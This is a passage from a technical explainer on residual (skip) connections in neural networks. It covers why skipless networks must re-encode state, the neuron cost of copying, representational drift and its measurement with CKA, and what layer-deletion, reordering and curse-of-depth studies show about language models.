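Normalisation causes part of this self-repair. Deleting a component usually makes the final state vector shorter, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions have a larger effect on the output. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), in a review of this work, credits Rushing and Nanda with tracing some self-repair to normalisation and some to a small number of neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier component writes, and cancel less when that component is removed.

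### Erased writes

This kind of cancellation can mislead attribution even when nobody intervenes. In the worked example, layer 1 wrote −1 along the second entry, which removed half of what layer 0 had written there. Direct attribution still credits layer 0 with the full 2 and assigns the −1 to layer 1. The sum is correct, but half of layer 0's credit is for something that is no longer in the final residual stream.

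Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an extreme case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with $d = 512$. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remains in a later state $a$ using the projection ratio, $a \cdot b / \lVert b\rVert^2$, which is 1 if $b$ is fully present and 0 if it is gone. In the worked example, the ratio for layer 0 falls from 1 to 0.5. For one head in the first layer of GELU-4L, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, and then the attention heads of the third layer brought it down to 0.12. Six of the eight third-layer heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the first-layer head's output.

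Janiak and colleagues tested whether these heads were responding to the earlier write by subtracting it from the input to the heads' value matrices and leaving the rest of the stream unchanged. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading that write.

They then looked for prompts where this would mislead an analyst. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than for "top", and direct attribution assigns a substantial share of this difference to the erased head. When they replaced this head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its apparent contribution to "bottom" hardly changed. The head's output happens to point towards "bottom" whatever the text is, and later heads remove it. The attributions of four other heads, which were also high on this kind of prompt, did change sharply under the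 same test, as expected if those heads were using the prompt.

Across random training text, the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of the first head's apparent effect on the choice between the model's top two tokens. Janiak and colleagues recommend trying attribution on prompts with different correct answers and combining it with activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt and reruns the rest of the model to see what changes. They studied a single head in a small model and did not establish how common such strong erasure is in larger models.

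## Why must a network without skip connections re-encode everything at every layer?

Suppose layer 0 of a language model detects that a word is a person's name, and layer 20 uses this fact. In a residual network, layer 0 adds a vector to the state and the skip connections of layers 1 to 19 carry it along, so those layers can ignore it. In a skipless network, where $x_{l+1} = F_l(x_l)$, layer 20 receives only what layer 19 outputs, layer 19 receives only what layer 18 outputs, and so on. Each of the 19 layers in between has to pick the fact out of its input and write it into its output, next to whatever else it computes. If one layer leaves it out, no later layer can get it back from that state. (In a transformer, another token's state might still hold a copy.)

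*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu et al., 2016) gave an early version of this argument. It describes a network as an algorithm with a state, where an ordinary layer has to both change the state and pass on the parts worth preserving. ResNets preserve the state explicitly by adding each layer's output to it. The paper's DenseNet appends each output to the state instead, so no layer has to replicate anything and a layer can be as narrow as 12 channels.

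A layer without a skip connection only has to re-encode what later layers need, so "everything" is a slight exaggeration. An image classifier, for example, can discard most of the picture. Re-encoding also doesn't always noticeably hurt performance. In the original ResNet experiments, the 18-layer network without skip connections had almost the same error as the one with them.

The difference between the two designs is easiest to see with two different states, $a$ and $b$, that enter the same layer. A skipless layer merges them if $F(a) = F(b)$, and from then on the network cannot tell them apart. This happens easily. A ReLU sends both (1, −2) and (1, −5) to (1, 0). A residual layer merges them only if $a + F(a) = b + F(b)$, which means

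$$F(b) - F(a) = a - b$$

so the layer's output has to cancel the difference between the two states exactly.

### What a copy costs

A layer that only multiplies by a matrix copies its input if the matrix is the identity. The non-linear function is what makes copying expensive. One ReLU neuron can carry a number only while the number is positive, but two neurons can carry any number, because

$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

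Two ReLU neurons can copy a number $x$ by holding $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$, with the output subtracting the second from the first. For $x = -0.7$ they hold 0 and 0.7, and the subtraction gives −0.7. *Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) gives the weights for copying a whole state of $d$ numbers with $2d$ neurons. The input matrix stacks the identity on top of its negative, and the output matrix subtracts the second half of the neurons' values from the first. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that a ReLU network of any depth can copy its input at this width.

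A standard MLP has $4d$ neurons, so the copy uses half of them. In GPT-2 small that would be 1,536 of the 3,072 neurons in every layer. (GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but the same identity holds for it.)

Some copies need fewer neurons. If no entry of the state is negative, one ReLU neuron per number is enough, as *Learning Identity Mappings with Residual Gates* (2016) observes. One neuron is also enough if it has a bias, a constant that it adds to its input. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 10) - 10$ equals $x$ for every $x$ above −10. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves more generally that $r$ neurons with biases can represent any linear map of rank $r$ on a limited region of inputs. Copying $d$ numbers has rank $d$, so on such a region it takes $d$ neurons instead of $2d$.

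*RMNet* (Meng, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) removes skip connections from trained ResNets without changing the output, because the connections take up memory when the network is in use. It adds filters to the first convolution of each block, one per input channel, that copy the channels unchanged. The ReLU leaves the copies alone because the states of a 2015-style ResNet are never negative, and the second convolution adds the copies to its own result. If the block had $C$ channels throughout, its middle now has $2C$ and both convolutions have twice as many weights. Batch normalisation can also preserve the copies, because after training it subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored standard deviation, and its own scale and shift can undo both.

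Attention is worse at copying, because without a skip connection a token keeps its own content only to the extent that it attends to itself. An exact copy needs a weight of 1 on the token itself and 0 on all the others. Softmax produces those weights only if the token's own score is infinitely higher than the rest. In a sequence of 100 tokens where the other 99 scores are tied, the token's own score has to be about 9.2 higher than theirs to get a weight of 0.99.

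Bobby He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, point out that this also blocks learning. A softmax in this state passes no gradient to the queries and keys, so the attention pattern stays close to pure copying throughout training. (A weight $p$ changes by $p(1-p)$ per unit of score, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.)

Copying would also take up the attention heads. Each GPT-2 head reads so few dimensions that all 12 heads in a layer would have to attend to the token itself to carry its whole state, leaving none to bring in information from other tokens. A head can split its attention, but it then adds the token's own information to that of other tokens in the same few dimensions. Over many layers, this averaging makes the tokens' states more and more alike, which is one reason transformers without skip connections are hard to train.

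Normalisation adds a smaller loss. A skipless pre-norm layer computes $M(\mathrm{N}(x))$, where $M$ is attention or the MLP, so $M$ never receives the length of the state. For example, RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.85, 1.13), so even if $M$ copies its input perfectly, the output doesn't determine which vector was the original. In a residual layer, the skip path carries the original. RMSNorm loses one number out of $d$, and LayerNorm loses two because it also removes the mean. The loss matters most if the network uses the length, and it doesn't grow when more layers copy the same state.

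### Can a wider or better MLP replace the skip connection?

Copying and computing can share neurons, so reserving $2d$ of them for copying is more than necessary. Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, work out what copying actually requires in MLPs without biases, the kind in Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They ask whether another MLP of the same width, without the skip connection, can compute exactly the same function as a residual block $x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$.

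Most current language models use gated MLPs, and a bias-free gated MLP of any width cannot exactly reproduce the output of a residual block, $x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$, without a skip connection of its own. Each neuron in a gated MLP outputs a product, $g(w \cdot x)\,(v \cdot x)$, where $w$ and $v$ are learned vectors and $g$ is a smooth function with $g(0) = 0$. If $x$ is small and you halve it, both factors roughly halve, so the output falls to about a quarter. The skip connection's contribution, $x$ itself, falls only to a half, so the neurons cannot match it near zero. Adding layers does not help either, because at the origin the Jacobian of a stack of residual blocks is the identity, while that of a stack of skipless blocks is the zero matrix. In the special case where the residual block's own MLP outputs zero, this means that a bias-free gated MLP cannot copy its input exactly at any width.

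With plain ReLU or GELU, a skipless MLP of the same width can match the block, but only if some group of the block's neurons happens to satisfy

$$W_O^S\, W_I^S = -I$$

where $W_I^S$ and $W_O^S$ are the parts of the input and output matrices that belong to the group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Reversing the read directions of those neurons then adds exactly the missing $x$. The condition is a set of $d^2$ equations, and randomly chosen weights satisfy it with probability zero.

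For almost all weights, a ReLU layer needs $d$ extra neurons to rebuild its input $x$, and $d - 1$ are too few. If an existing neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, adding one that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-w \cdot x)$ makes $w \cdot x$ recoverable as the difference between their outputs. With $d$ such pairs, the layer can rebuild all of $x$. A standard MLP therefore needs $5d$ neurons instead of $4d$ to do without its skip connection.

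These are theorems about exact equality on all inputs. Mijoski and Karbevski note that two blocks can approximate each other arbitrarily closely and still be different functions. The argument for gated MLPs also depends on inputs close to zero, which an MLP in a pre-norm transformer never receives, because the normalisation gives every input about the same length. And if one entry of the state were roughly constant, a gate that reads only that entry would stay nearly fixed, and its neuron could copy a number almost perfectly. So the gated result rules out an exact replacement but doesn't establish that a skipless transformer must copy badly.

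### Two kinds of drift

"Representational drift" between layers can mean two things. A layer can lose information, as the ReLU did when it merged (1, −2) with (1, −5). Or it can keep all the information but move it to other directions, so that anything that still reads it from the old directions fails.

A two-dimensional example shows the second kind. The state starts at (1, 0), and a fixed probe measures the cosine between the state and the direction (1, 0). Each layer has no skip connection and rotates its input by 30°. This loses no information, since rotating back recovers the input exactly. But the probe reads 0.87 after one layer, 0.50 after two and 0 after three.

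Suppose instead that each residual layer adds a copy of the state, rotated by 90° and scaled by 0.1. The first layer changes (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), a turn of 5.7°, and each later layer turns the state by the same angle.

| Layers passed | Probe, skipless layers | Probe, residual layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.96 |

The gap comes from the size of the update. An update at most 0.1 times as long as the state cannot turn it by more than about 5.7°. But the residual form also allows large updates. The 30° rotation can be written as $x + F(x)$, with an update about half as long as the state. Small updates can also add up. For example, sixteen turns of 5.7° in the same direction total just over 90°, and the probe's reading returns to about 0. If the sixteen updates were instead perpendicular to the starting state and to one another, each 0.1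 times as long as that state, the cosine between the starting and final states would still be 0.93. We would have to measure a trained network to know which case it resembles.

We should expect arbitrary rotations particularly in networks without skip connections, because each state can have its own rotation. Layer $l$'s output matrix can include a rotation $R_{l+1}$ and layer $l+1$'s input matrix can undo it, with no effect on any other layer. A skip connection carries the state from one layer to the next in the old coordinates, so $R_{l+1}$ has to equal $R_l$. Rotating the whole residual stream therefore changes nothing only if the same rotation $R$ applies at every layer.

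Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with the simplest case, two linear layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$. Without skip connections, $(W_2 R^\top)(R W_1) = W_2 W_1$, so the inserted rotation cancels and the loss is the same for every $R$. With skip connections the product is

$$(I + W_2 R^\top)(I + R W_1) = I + W_2 R^\top + R W_1 + W_2 W_1$$

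and the two middle terms depend on $R$. They also find that linear residual layers have other ways to change coordinates without changing the output, so the skip connection does not settle the matter by itself.

### Does training find the copy?

A wide enough network without skip connections can copy its input, so whether it re-encodes everything depends on what training tends to find. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training such networks to output their own input. All of the networks had the capacity to copy. For example, the fully connected ones had 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer for images of 784 pixels, more than the 1,568 that the ReLU construction needs.

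A 20-layer convolutional network, a 10-layer fully connected network and a single-layer fully connected network were trained to copy their input, using 60,000 handwritten digits as examples. All three reproduced new digits well, but only the convolutional network came reasonably close to copying images that were not digits. The fully connected networks had learned to copy digits but not images in general.

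They then trained on a single image of a 7. Convolutional networks of up to about five layers learned to copy their input fairly accurately, but a 20-layer one learned to output the 7 whatever the input was, and giving it many more channels per layer hardly helped. A single example is an extreme test, and the same 20-layer design did learn to copy when trained on 60,000 images. The experiment does show that a network with enough neurons to copy its input won't necessarily learn to do so.

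In the same single-image networks, Zhang and colleagues used a simple classifier, which compares images by inner product, to tell digits apart based on each layer's state. In some networks the classifier's error rose in the middle layers and fell again in later ones, which they describe as a loss and then a recovery of information. But a network without skip connections can't recover lost information, because each state depends only on the one before. The middle layers must still have held the information in a form the classifier couldn't read, which the paper allows is possible. This makes the result an example of the second kind of drift in a trained network.

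A network can also be useful without copying its input exactly at every layer. Bobby He and colleagues used specially designed attention to train deep transformers with neither skip connections nor normalisation, and these matched the performance of standard transformers after about five times as many training steps.

### Erasing on purpose

A residual network keeps its state by default and has to compute $-x$ to erase it. If $F(x) = -x + G(x)$, the next state is $G(x)$, as in a layer without a skip connection. Erasing the whole state takes as many neurons as copying it, because the same neurons can write $-x$ if the signs of their output weights are reversed. Mijoski and Karbevski's results also apply to erasing, so a gated MLP without biases cannot exactly erase its input.

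Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argue in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* that if copying is hard to learn, then the negative copy a ResNet layer needs to replace a feature should be at least as hard. Since the residual form helps in practice, they conclude that layers must typically stay close to their input and refine it instead of replacing it. The argument is indirect and concerns whole states. Erasing a single direction takes only a neuron or two, and trained transformers do this, as shown by the heads in GELU-4L that removed most of an earlier head's output.

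A pre-norm layer also receives the same normalised vector for $x$ and $2x$, so it writes the same update for both. Erasing both states would require different updates, $-x$ and $-2x$, so the layer can erase a state of one particular length but not states of every length.

### When a residual layer cannot lose information

Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, give a condition that guarantees a residual layer loses nothing. It uses the Lipschitz constant of $F$, the smallest number $c$ for which

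$$\lVert F(a) - F(b) \rVert \le c\, \lVert a - b \rVert$$

for all $a$ and $b$. In other words, the outputs of $F$ are never more than $c$ times as far apart as the inputs. If $c$ is below 1, then $x + F(x)$ is invertible: every output comes from exactly one input.

Part of the proof follows from the earlier point about merging. Two states can merge only if $F$ produces outputs exactly as far apart as the states themselves, which is impossible with $c$ below 1. The rest of the proof is a method for finding the input $x$ from the output $y$. It starts with $y$ as a guess for $x$ and repeatedly replaces the guess with $y - F(\text{guess})$. Each round multiplies the error by at most $c$. For $F(x) = 0.5x$ and $y = 3$, the guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.06, approaching the true input, 2. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) applies the same condition to attention and notes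 that a stack of invertible layers is also invertible.

To meet the condition, Behrmann and colleagues rescaled the weight matrices during training so that none of them could stretch a vector. The resulting image classifiers did about as well as ordinary ResNets on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so these tasks don't require a network to destroy information. Ordinary ResNets aren't guaranteed to be invertible, and in a small one-dimensional example, one sent different inputs along paths that merged. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since $F(x) = 2x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and $x + F(x) = 3x$ is still invertible.

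The same condition has the opposite effect in a network without skip connections. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, after 20 layers any two states are at most about 12% as far apart as they were at the start. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes how gradients also shrink on the way back through layers with constants of at most 1, which limits what the network can express.

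The theorem doesn't cover pre-norm transformers. Two very short vectors can be very close together yet point in different directions, and RMSNorm maps them to points far apart, so $F_l$ has no useful Lipschitz constant near zero. The states in actual transformers stay well away from zero, so the layers may well be invertible on the inputs they receive, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Invertibility is also a weak guarantee. With the update $F(x) = -0.9x$, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, the layer outputs $0.1x$, and recovering $x$ from that magnifies any error tenfold. The condition doesn't prevent the second kind of drift either. The 30° rotation, written in residual form, has a Lipschitz constant of 0.52, so the layer is invertible, but the fixed probe still outputs 0 after three such layers.

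## Do layers share one representation, and lose it when skips are removed?

Researchers can test the argument about coordinates on trained networks. If it is right, states at nearby depths in a network with skip connections should point in similar directions, and a layer should still work when it receives a state from a slightly different depth. Without skip connections, a layer should work poorly on a state from any depth but its own. Some experiments compare the states, while others delete or reorder layers in a trained network and measure how much performance drops.

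### Telling a rotation from a real change

Run $n$ inputs through a network and collect one layer's states in a matrix $X$, with one row per input and the average row subtracted. The product $K = XX^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table of dot products, and $K_{ij}$ is large when the layer gives inputs $i$ and $j$ similar states. Another layer with states $Y$ has its own table, $L = YY^\top$. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine between them:

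$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}$$

CKA became a standard way to compare network layers after *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Rotating all of a layer's states doesn't change CKA, because $(YR)(YR)^\top = YRR^\top Y^\top = L$. It does change cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between an input's states at two layers. Two layers with high CKA but low cosine similarity therefore arrange the inputs similarly but along different directions.

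*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) uses a third measure, the linearity score. With $X$ and $Y$ each scaled to a total length of 1, the score is 1 minus the smallest squared error between $XA$ and $Y$ over all matrices $A$. Since $A$ can be any matrix, a rotation doesn't lower this score either.

Suppose four inputs have the states (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) at one layer. The table compares these with two possible sets of states at the next layer.

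| What the next layer does | CKA | Cosine similarity | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates every state by 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubles the second entry | 0.86 | 1 | 1 |

Only cosine similarity falls when the coordinates rotate, and only CKA falls when the layer stretches one direction more than another.

CKA can mislead because it is sensitive to outliers. Cosine similarity can be high just because all the states contain the same large offset, so careful studies subtract the average state first. Cosine similarity also requires both layers to have the same $d$, so it can't compare layers across a ResNet's changes of resolution.

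Comparisons between separately trained networks need to ignore rotation. The 2019 paper tried to match each of the 12 sublayers in one transformer encoder with its counterpart in another, using ten encoders that differed only in their random starting weights. CKA picked the right sublayer in 74% to 96% of cases, depending on where in the sublayer the states came from.

### Networks trained with and without skip connections

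*Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) applied CKA and cosine similarity to DeiT-S, a 12-layer vision transformer. DeiT-S splits an image into patches and treats each as a token. It also has a class token, whose final state the classifier uses to identify the object in the image.

Jiang and colleagues trained the model on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, and compared the class token's state at each layer with its state at the last one. CKA and cosine similarity followed the same trend, rising towards the last layer. The final classifier, applied directly to each layer's state, also became more accurate towards the last layer. If the coordinates had rotated from layer to layer, CKA could have stayed high while the cosine similarity fell, so they conclude that there is little or no rotation between layers.

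The states still change a lot across layers. On ImageNet, their similarity fell quickly with the distance between layers, and layers far apart had almost perpendicular states. On CIFAR-10, an easier task, the upper layers all had similar states.

To test whether skip connections were responsible, they trained 9-layer MLPs on MNIST with and without them. With skip connections, each layer's CKA similarity to the last layer followed layer-wise accuracy. Without them, it followed neither accuracy nor cosine similarity, so a layer could have high CKA similarity to the last one even though the final classifier performed poorly on its states.

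Free rotation would produce this pattern, but the evidence is one small experiment on handwritten digits, and the rotation is inferred from a disagreement between scores. A more direct check would fit a rotation from each layer to the last and see whether the classifier then works.

Another of their results suggests that skip connections still leave considerable misalignment between layers. They trained DeiT-S with an extra loss that applies the final classifier to every layer. On CIFAR-10, the final classifier reached nearly full training accuracy at about layer 7 with this loss, whereas with ordinary training its accuracy kept rising until layer 12. On ImageNet, letting this model stop early made it 1.36 times faster, but its accuracy was 77.96%, compared with 80.28% for the ordinary model.

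They also prove that the cosine similarity with the last layer rises steadily if each input's state moves along a straight line from the first layer to the last. The straight-line path is an assumption about transformers, and some of their images break the pattern. In ResNets, Li and Papyan (2024, *Residual Alignment*) observed states that do lie on a line, equally spaced.

Li and Papyan looked for the cause in the residual Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $F_l$, which excludes the identity contributed by the skip connection. They used the singular value decomposition to find the 30 strongest read and write directions of one block, then checked whether those directions also diagonalized another block's Jacobian.

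In trained ResNets, the leading directions matched across almost every pair of blocks, but no such match appeared before training. The match appeared in fully connected and convolutional ResNets on five image datasets. The number of matching directions was at most about the number of classes, which is around ten for CIFAR-10 in fully connected networks with $d = 512$.

The strength of the leading piece in block $i$ was about $1/i$, which is consistent with equal steps. If a state starts near zero and every block moves it the same distance along a line, it is $i$ steps long after $i$ blocks, so the next step adds $1/i$ of its length.

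In a network of 8 fully connected blocks without skip connections, each block's directions fitted its own Jacobian, as they must, but not those of the other blocks. The network had only 8 blocks because training failed with 16. The ResNet's blocks work along a common set of directions, unlike those of the network without skips.

The test doesn't show whether the skipless blocks perform similar computations in rotated coordinates or different ones. The shared directions are also few and tied to the classes. Li and Papyan trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and found that it strengthens the effect. They didn't test transformers. The next section covers the separate question of whether a network's weight matrices line up.

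### Removing the skip connections from one block

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, ran the most direct test on a transformer. They first computed CKA between all pairs of layers in several vision transformers and ResNets. The vision transformers' states were fairly uniform, with high similarity between low and high layers. The ResNets also have skip connections, but their layers fell into separate stages, and their low and high layers were much less similar.

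The vision transformer carried more of each state through the skip path than the ResNet did. The ratio of the length of the state on the skip path to the length of the update was much higher in the vision transformer, and it also depended on the token. In the first half of the vision transformer, the class token's state mostly passed through unchanged while the image patches received large updates. In the second half, the pattern reversed.

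They then trained several vision transformers from scratch, each without the skip connections in one block. The layers before that block resembled one another, and so did the layers after it, but the two groups had very little in common. Removing the skip connections from a middle block lowered performance by about 4%.

CKA doesn't change under rotation, so if the block had only rotated its input, CKA across the gap would have stayed at 1. The block must also have changed which inputs have similar states, probably in part because attention copies badly without a skip connection, as the last section explained, and mixes the patches together instead.

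Vision transformers normally share one representation across all their layers. But the loss of accuracy is small, so they can evidently work with two quite different representations, one on each side of the block, as long as they are trained that way from the start.

### Almost linear from layer to layer

Razzhigaev and colleagues measured the linearity score between neighbouring layers in open language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and OPT, and found values around 0.99. These high scores mostly reflect the size of the updates, although the paper's title suggests a finding about what the layers compute.

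Suppose every update is a tenth as long as the state it joins. If $A$ is the identity, the prediction for the next state is the current state, and the relative squared error is about $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The best $A$ does at least as well, so the score is at least about 0.99 whatever the layer computes. Razzhigaev and colleagues also partly attribute the high linearity to small updates. When they subtracted each layer's input state, leaving only what the layer added, the linearity dropped considerably.

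They call this subtraction "without residuals", but they didn't train any network without skip connections, so the drop doesn't show what happens in one. A pure rotation also scores 1, so a score of 0.99 can't establish that two layers share coordinates. In these models, the evidence for shared coordinates is the small size of the updates, since a short update can't turn the state far.

The same paper tests more directly whether shared coordinates help, by training Mistral-style models with 150 million and 650 million weights and an added loss term that rewards high cosine similarity between neighbouring states. With this term, the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 41.1 to 42.8 for the smaller model and from 43.3 to 46.1 for the larger. The gains are small, but keeping neighbouring states closer together did not make the models worse. The updates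 also became less linear, which suggests that layers can do complicated work while staying close to a common representation.

### Deleting and reordering layers

Comparing states shows how similar they are but not whether the network depends on the similarity. Veit, Wilber and Belongie ran the first well-known test of that dependence in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). They trained a 110-layer pre-activation ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, then deleted one block at a time, leaving its skip connection in place, without further training. They also deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG, a convolutional network without skip connections, in which they had given all layers the same width so that any layer could be removed.

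Deleting any one layer reduced the VGG to random guessing. Deleting a block from the ResNet made no noticeable difference, unless the block changed the resolution, and then the damage was modest. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

Removing more blocks raised the error gradually. It was around 20% with 10 of the 54 blocks gone, compared with 6.37% for the intact 110-layer network in He and colleagues' experiments. Veit and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, and again the error grew smoothly with the amount of shuffling.

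Unrelated rotations would explain why the VGG collapses when a layer is deleted, because the next layer would read each fact along the wrong direction. Deleting a layer from a residual network removes one term of the sum and leaves the others in place.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate this cause. Deleting a layer also removes its computation, and one layer out of 15 probably contributes more than one block out of 54. A skipless network of the same depth would be a fairer control, but such networks are hard to train.

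Veit and colleagues preferred a different explanation. Unrolling two residual blocks gives

$$x_2 = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1\big(x_0 + F_0(x_0)\big)$$

With two residual blocks, a signal can go through both, either one, or neither, which makes four paths. With 54 blocks there are $2^{54}$ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. A network without skips has only one path, so any deletion breaks it. "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" compares the ResNet to an ensemble, a group of separate models whose predictions are averaged, because ensembles also get worse gradually as members are removed. The comparison is loose because $F_1$ receives the whole sum $x_0 + F_0(x_0)$ and isn't linear, so the output doesn't divide into one part per path.

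*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on transformers and found that only the very first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely changed the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The paper attributes to Greff and colleagues the idea that adjacent layers encode "fundamentally similar representations", and takes the ResNet result as strong support for it.

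In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions.

The damage was concentrated in the first and last layers. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was similarly bad in some. In the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one, which Lad and colleagues take as a sign that some layers' operations can happen in either order.

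They suggest that the first layer moves the state from the embedding's coordinates to the ones the rest of the model uses. If so, a large change of coordinates takes place across a skip connection. They also computed CKA between layers and found blocks of similar layers rather than one uniform region.

They propose four stages of processing, in which the model joins pieces of words, builds up features, turns these into candidate next tokens and finally sharpens the prediction. In one test, a simple classifier predicted which meaning a word had from the word's state. It did best in the middle layers and worse towards the end. This suggests that the content of the state changes with depth, even when layers share a common set of coordinates.

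### The curse of depth

Newer studies have focused on how little the later layers of language models contribute. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 13B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually changed the score very little, and sometimes improved it. They also measured the angle between the states of successive layers. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half the layers were less than 36° from the layer before. In Llama 2 13B, the angle was close to zero throughout the last third of the model.

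They blame pre-norm, under which the state keeps growing while the updates stay about the same size. If the updates are unrelated and as long as $x_0$, the fourth one turns the state by about 27° and the 81st by only about 6°. The Jacobian of a layer shows the same thing. For a pre-norm sublayer $f$ it is

$$I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathrm{N}(x)}\,\frac{\partial \mathrm{N}(x)}{\partial x}$$

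Normalisation divides by the state's size, so the last factor shrinks as the state grows, and the layer's Jacobian approaches the identity. Heatmaps of the Jacobians of Llama 2 7B look increasingly diagonal with depth. According to the paper's summary, the variance of the state grows exponentially, but its theorem only shows that the growth is between linear and exponential.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found a similar change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths word problems. The length of each layer's update relative to the state was fairly constant up to the middle, then dropped sharply and rose again only in the last few layers. The direction of the updates changed at the same point. In much of the first half, updates tended to point against the state, which suggests erasing, while in the second half they tended to reinforce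 it.

This also seems to hold for larger models. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found that in the Qwen-2.5 family, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the number of effective layers grows with the model, but their share of all layers stays about the same. The share didn't rise for harder problems, or in models trained to reason at length before answering.

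*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers. Layers in the deeper models were less useful and easier to interchange. *LayerRoPE* trained narrow models with up to 512 layers. When every depth used the same learning rate, pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the 512-layer result comes from a single run.

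Protein models, which are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids instead of words, have the same problem. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 of these models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, while others fill in masked ones or remove noise step by step.

They skipped each layer at some positions and measured how much the later layers' computations changed at other positions. Skipping late layers usually had little effect, and the late layers had high CKA with each other. This pattern grew clearer as ESM2 grew from 35 million to 15 billion weights. In ESM3, which also takes in protein structure, the layers with the weakest effects and the most similar layers were instead mostly at the start of the network. So layers with little effect aren't limited to language models or to next-token prediction, and they aren't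 always the late ones.

Studies agree less on the remedy. Sun, Song and colleagues multiply the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$ to slow the growth of the state, and report that this improves models with 130 million to 7 billion weights. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this scaling did not increase the model's use of its later layers on any of three measures. Models that started shallow and gained layers during training did use their later layers more.

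### Redundant layers or a shared code?

These results suggest that a network may survive the deletion of a layer because that layer does little or because other layers do the same work. If so, surviving a deletion is not evidence that layers share coordinates.

Comparing pre-norm and post-norm transformers gives some support to the rival explanation. BERT-Large is post-norm but, like the pre-norm models, has a skip connection around every sublayer. When Sun, Song and colleagues removed its layers, the deep ones mattered most and the early ones least, the reverse of the pre-norm pattern. They found the same reversal in two 130-million-weight models that they trained identically except for the placement of the normalisation. Both kinds of model have skip connections, so skip connections alone can't determine which layers a network can do without.

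A layer can still be useful when later layers hardly react to it. Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on a prompt, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured how much each later layer's update changed. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed the later updates, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore do useful work, mostly without building on each other. Skipping them had much less effect on the predictions at later tokens.

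Another of their tests suggests why deeper models have so many layers of this kind. They fitted linear maps from the states of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper, separately trained one. Each layer of the shallow model matched best with the layer at the same relative depth in the deeper model. The deeper model seems to spread similar steps over more layers instead of adding new steps at the end.

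Reordering can separate the two explanations better than deletion can. If layers are merely redundant, running them in the wrong order should be no better than leaving them out. If they share coordinates and do different things, a layer should still contribute from the wrong place. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried this on Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large. They left the first and last few layers alone and changed how the model ran the ones in between, without retraining Llama. (BERT's standard benchmark includes some fine-tuning, which gave that model a chance to adapt.)

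| What they did to the middle layers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Skipped them | Gradual decline |
| Ran them in reverse order | Better than skipping |
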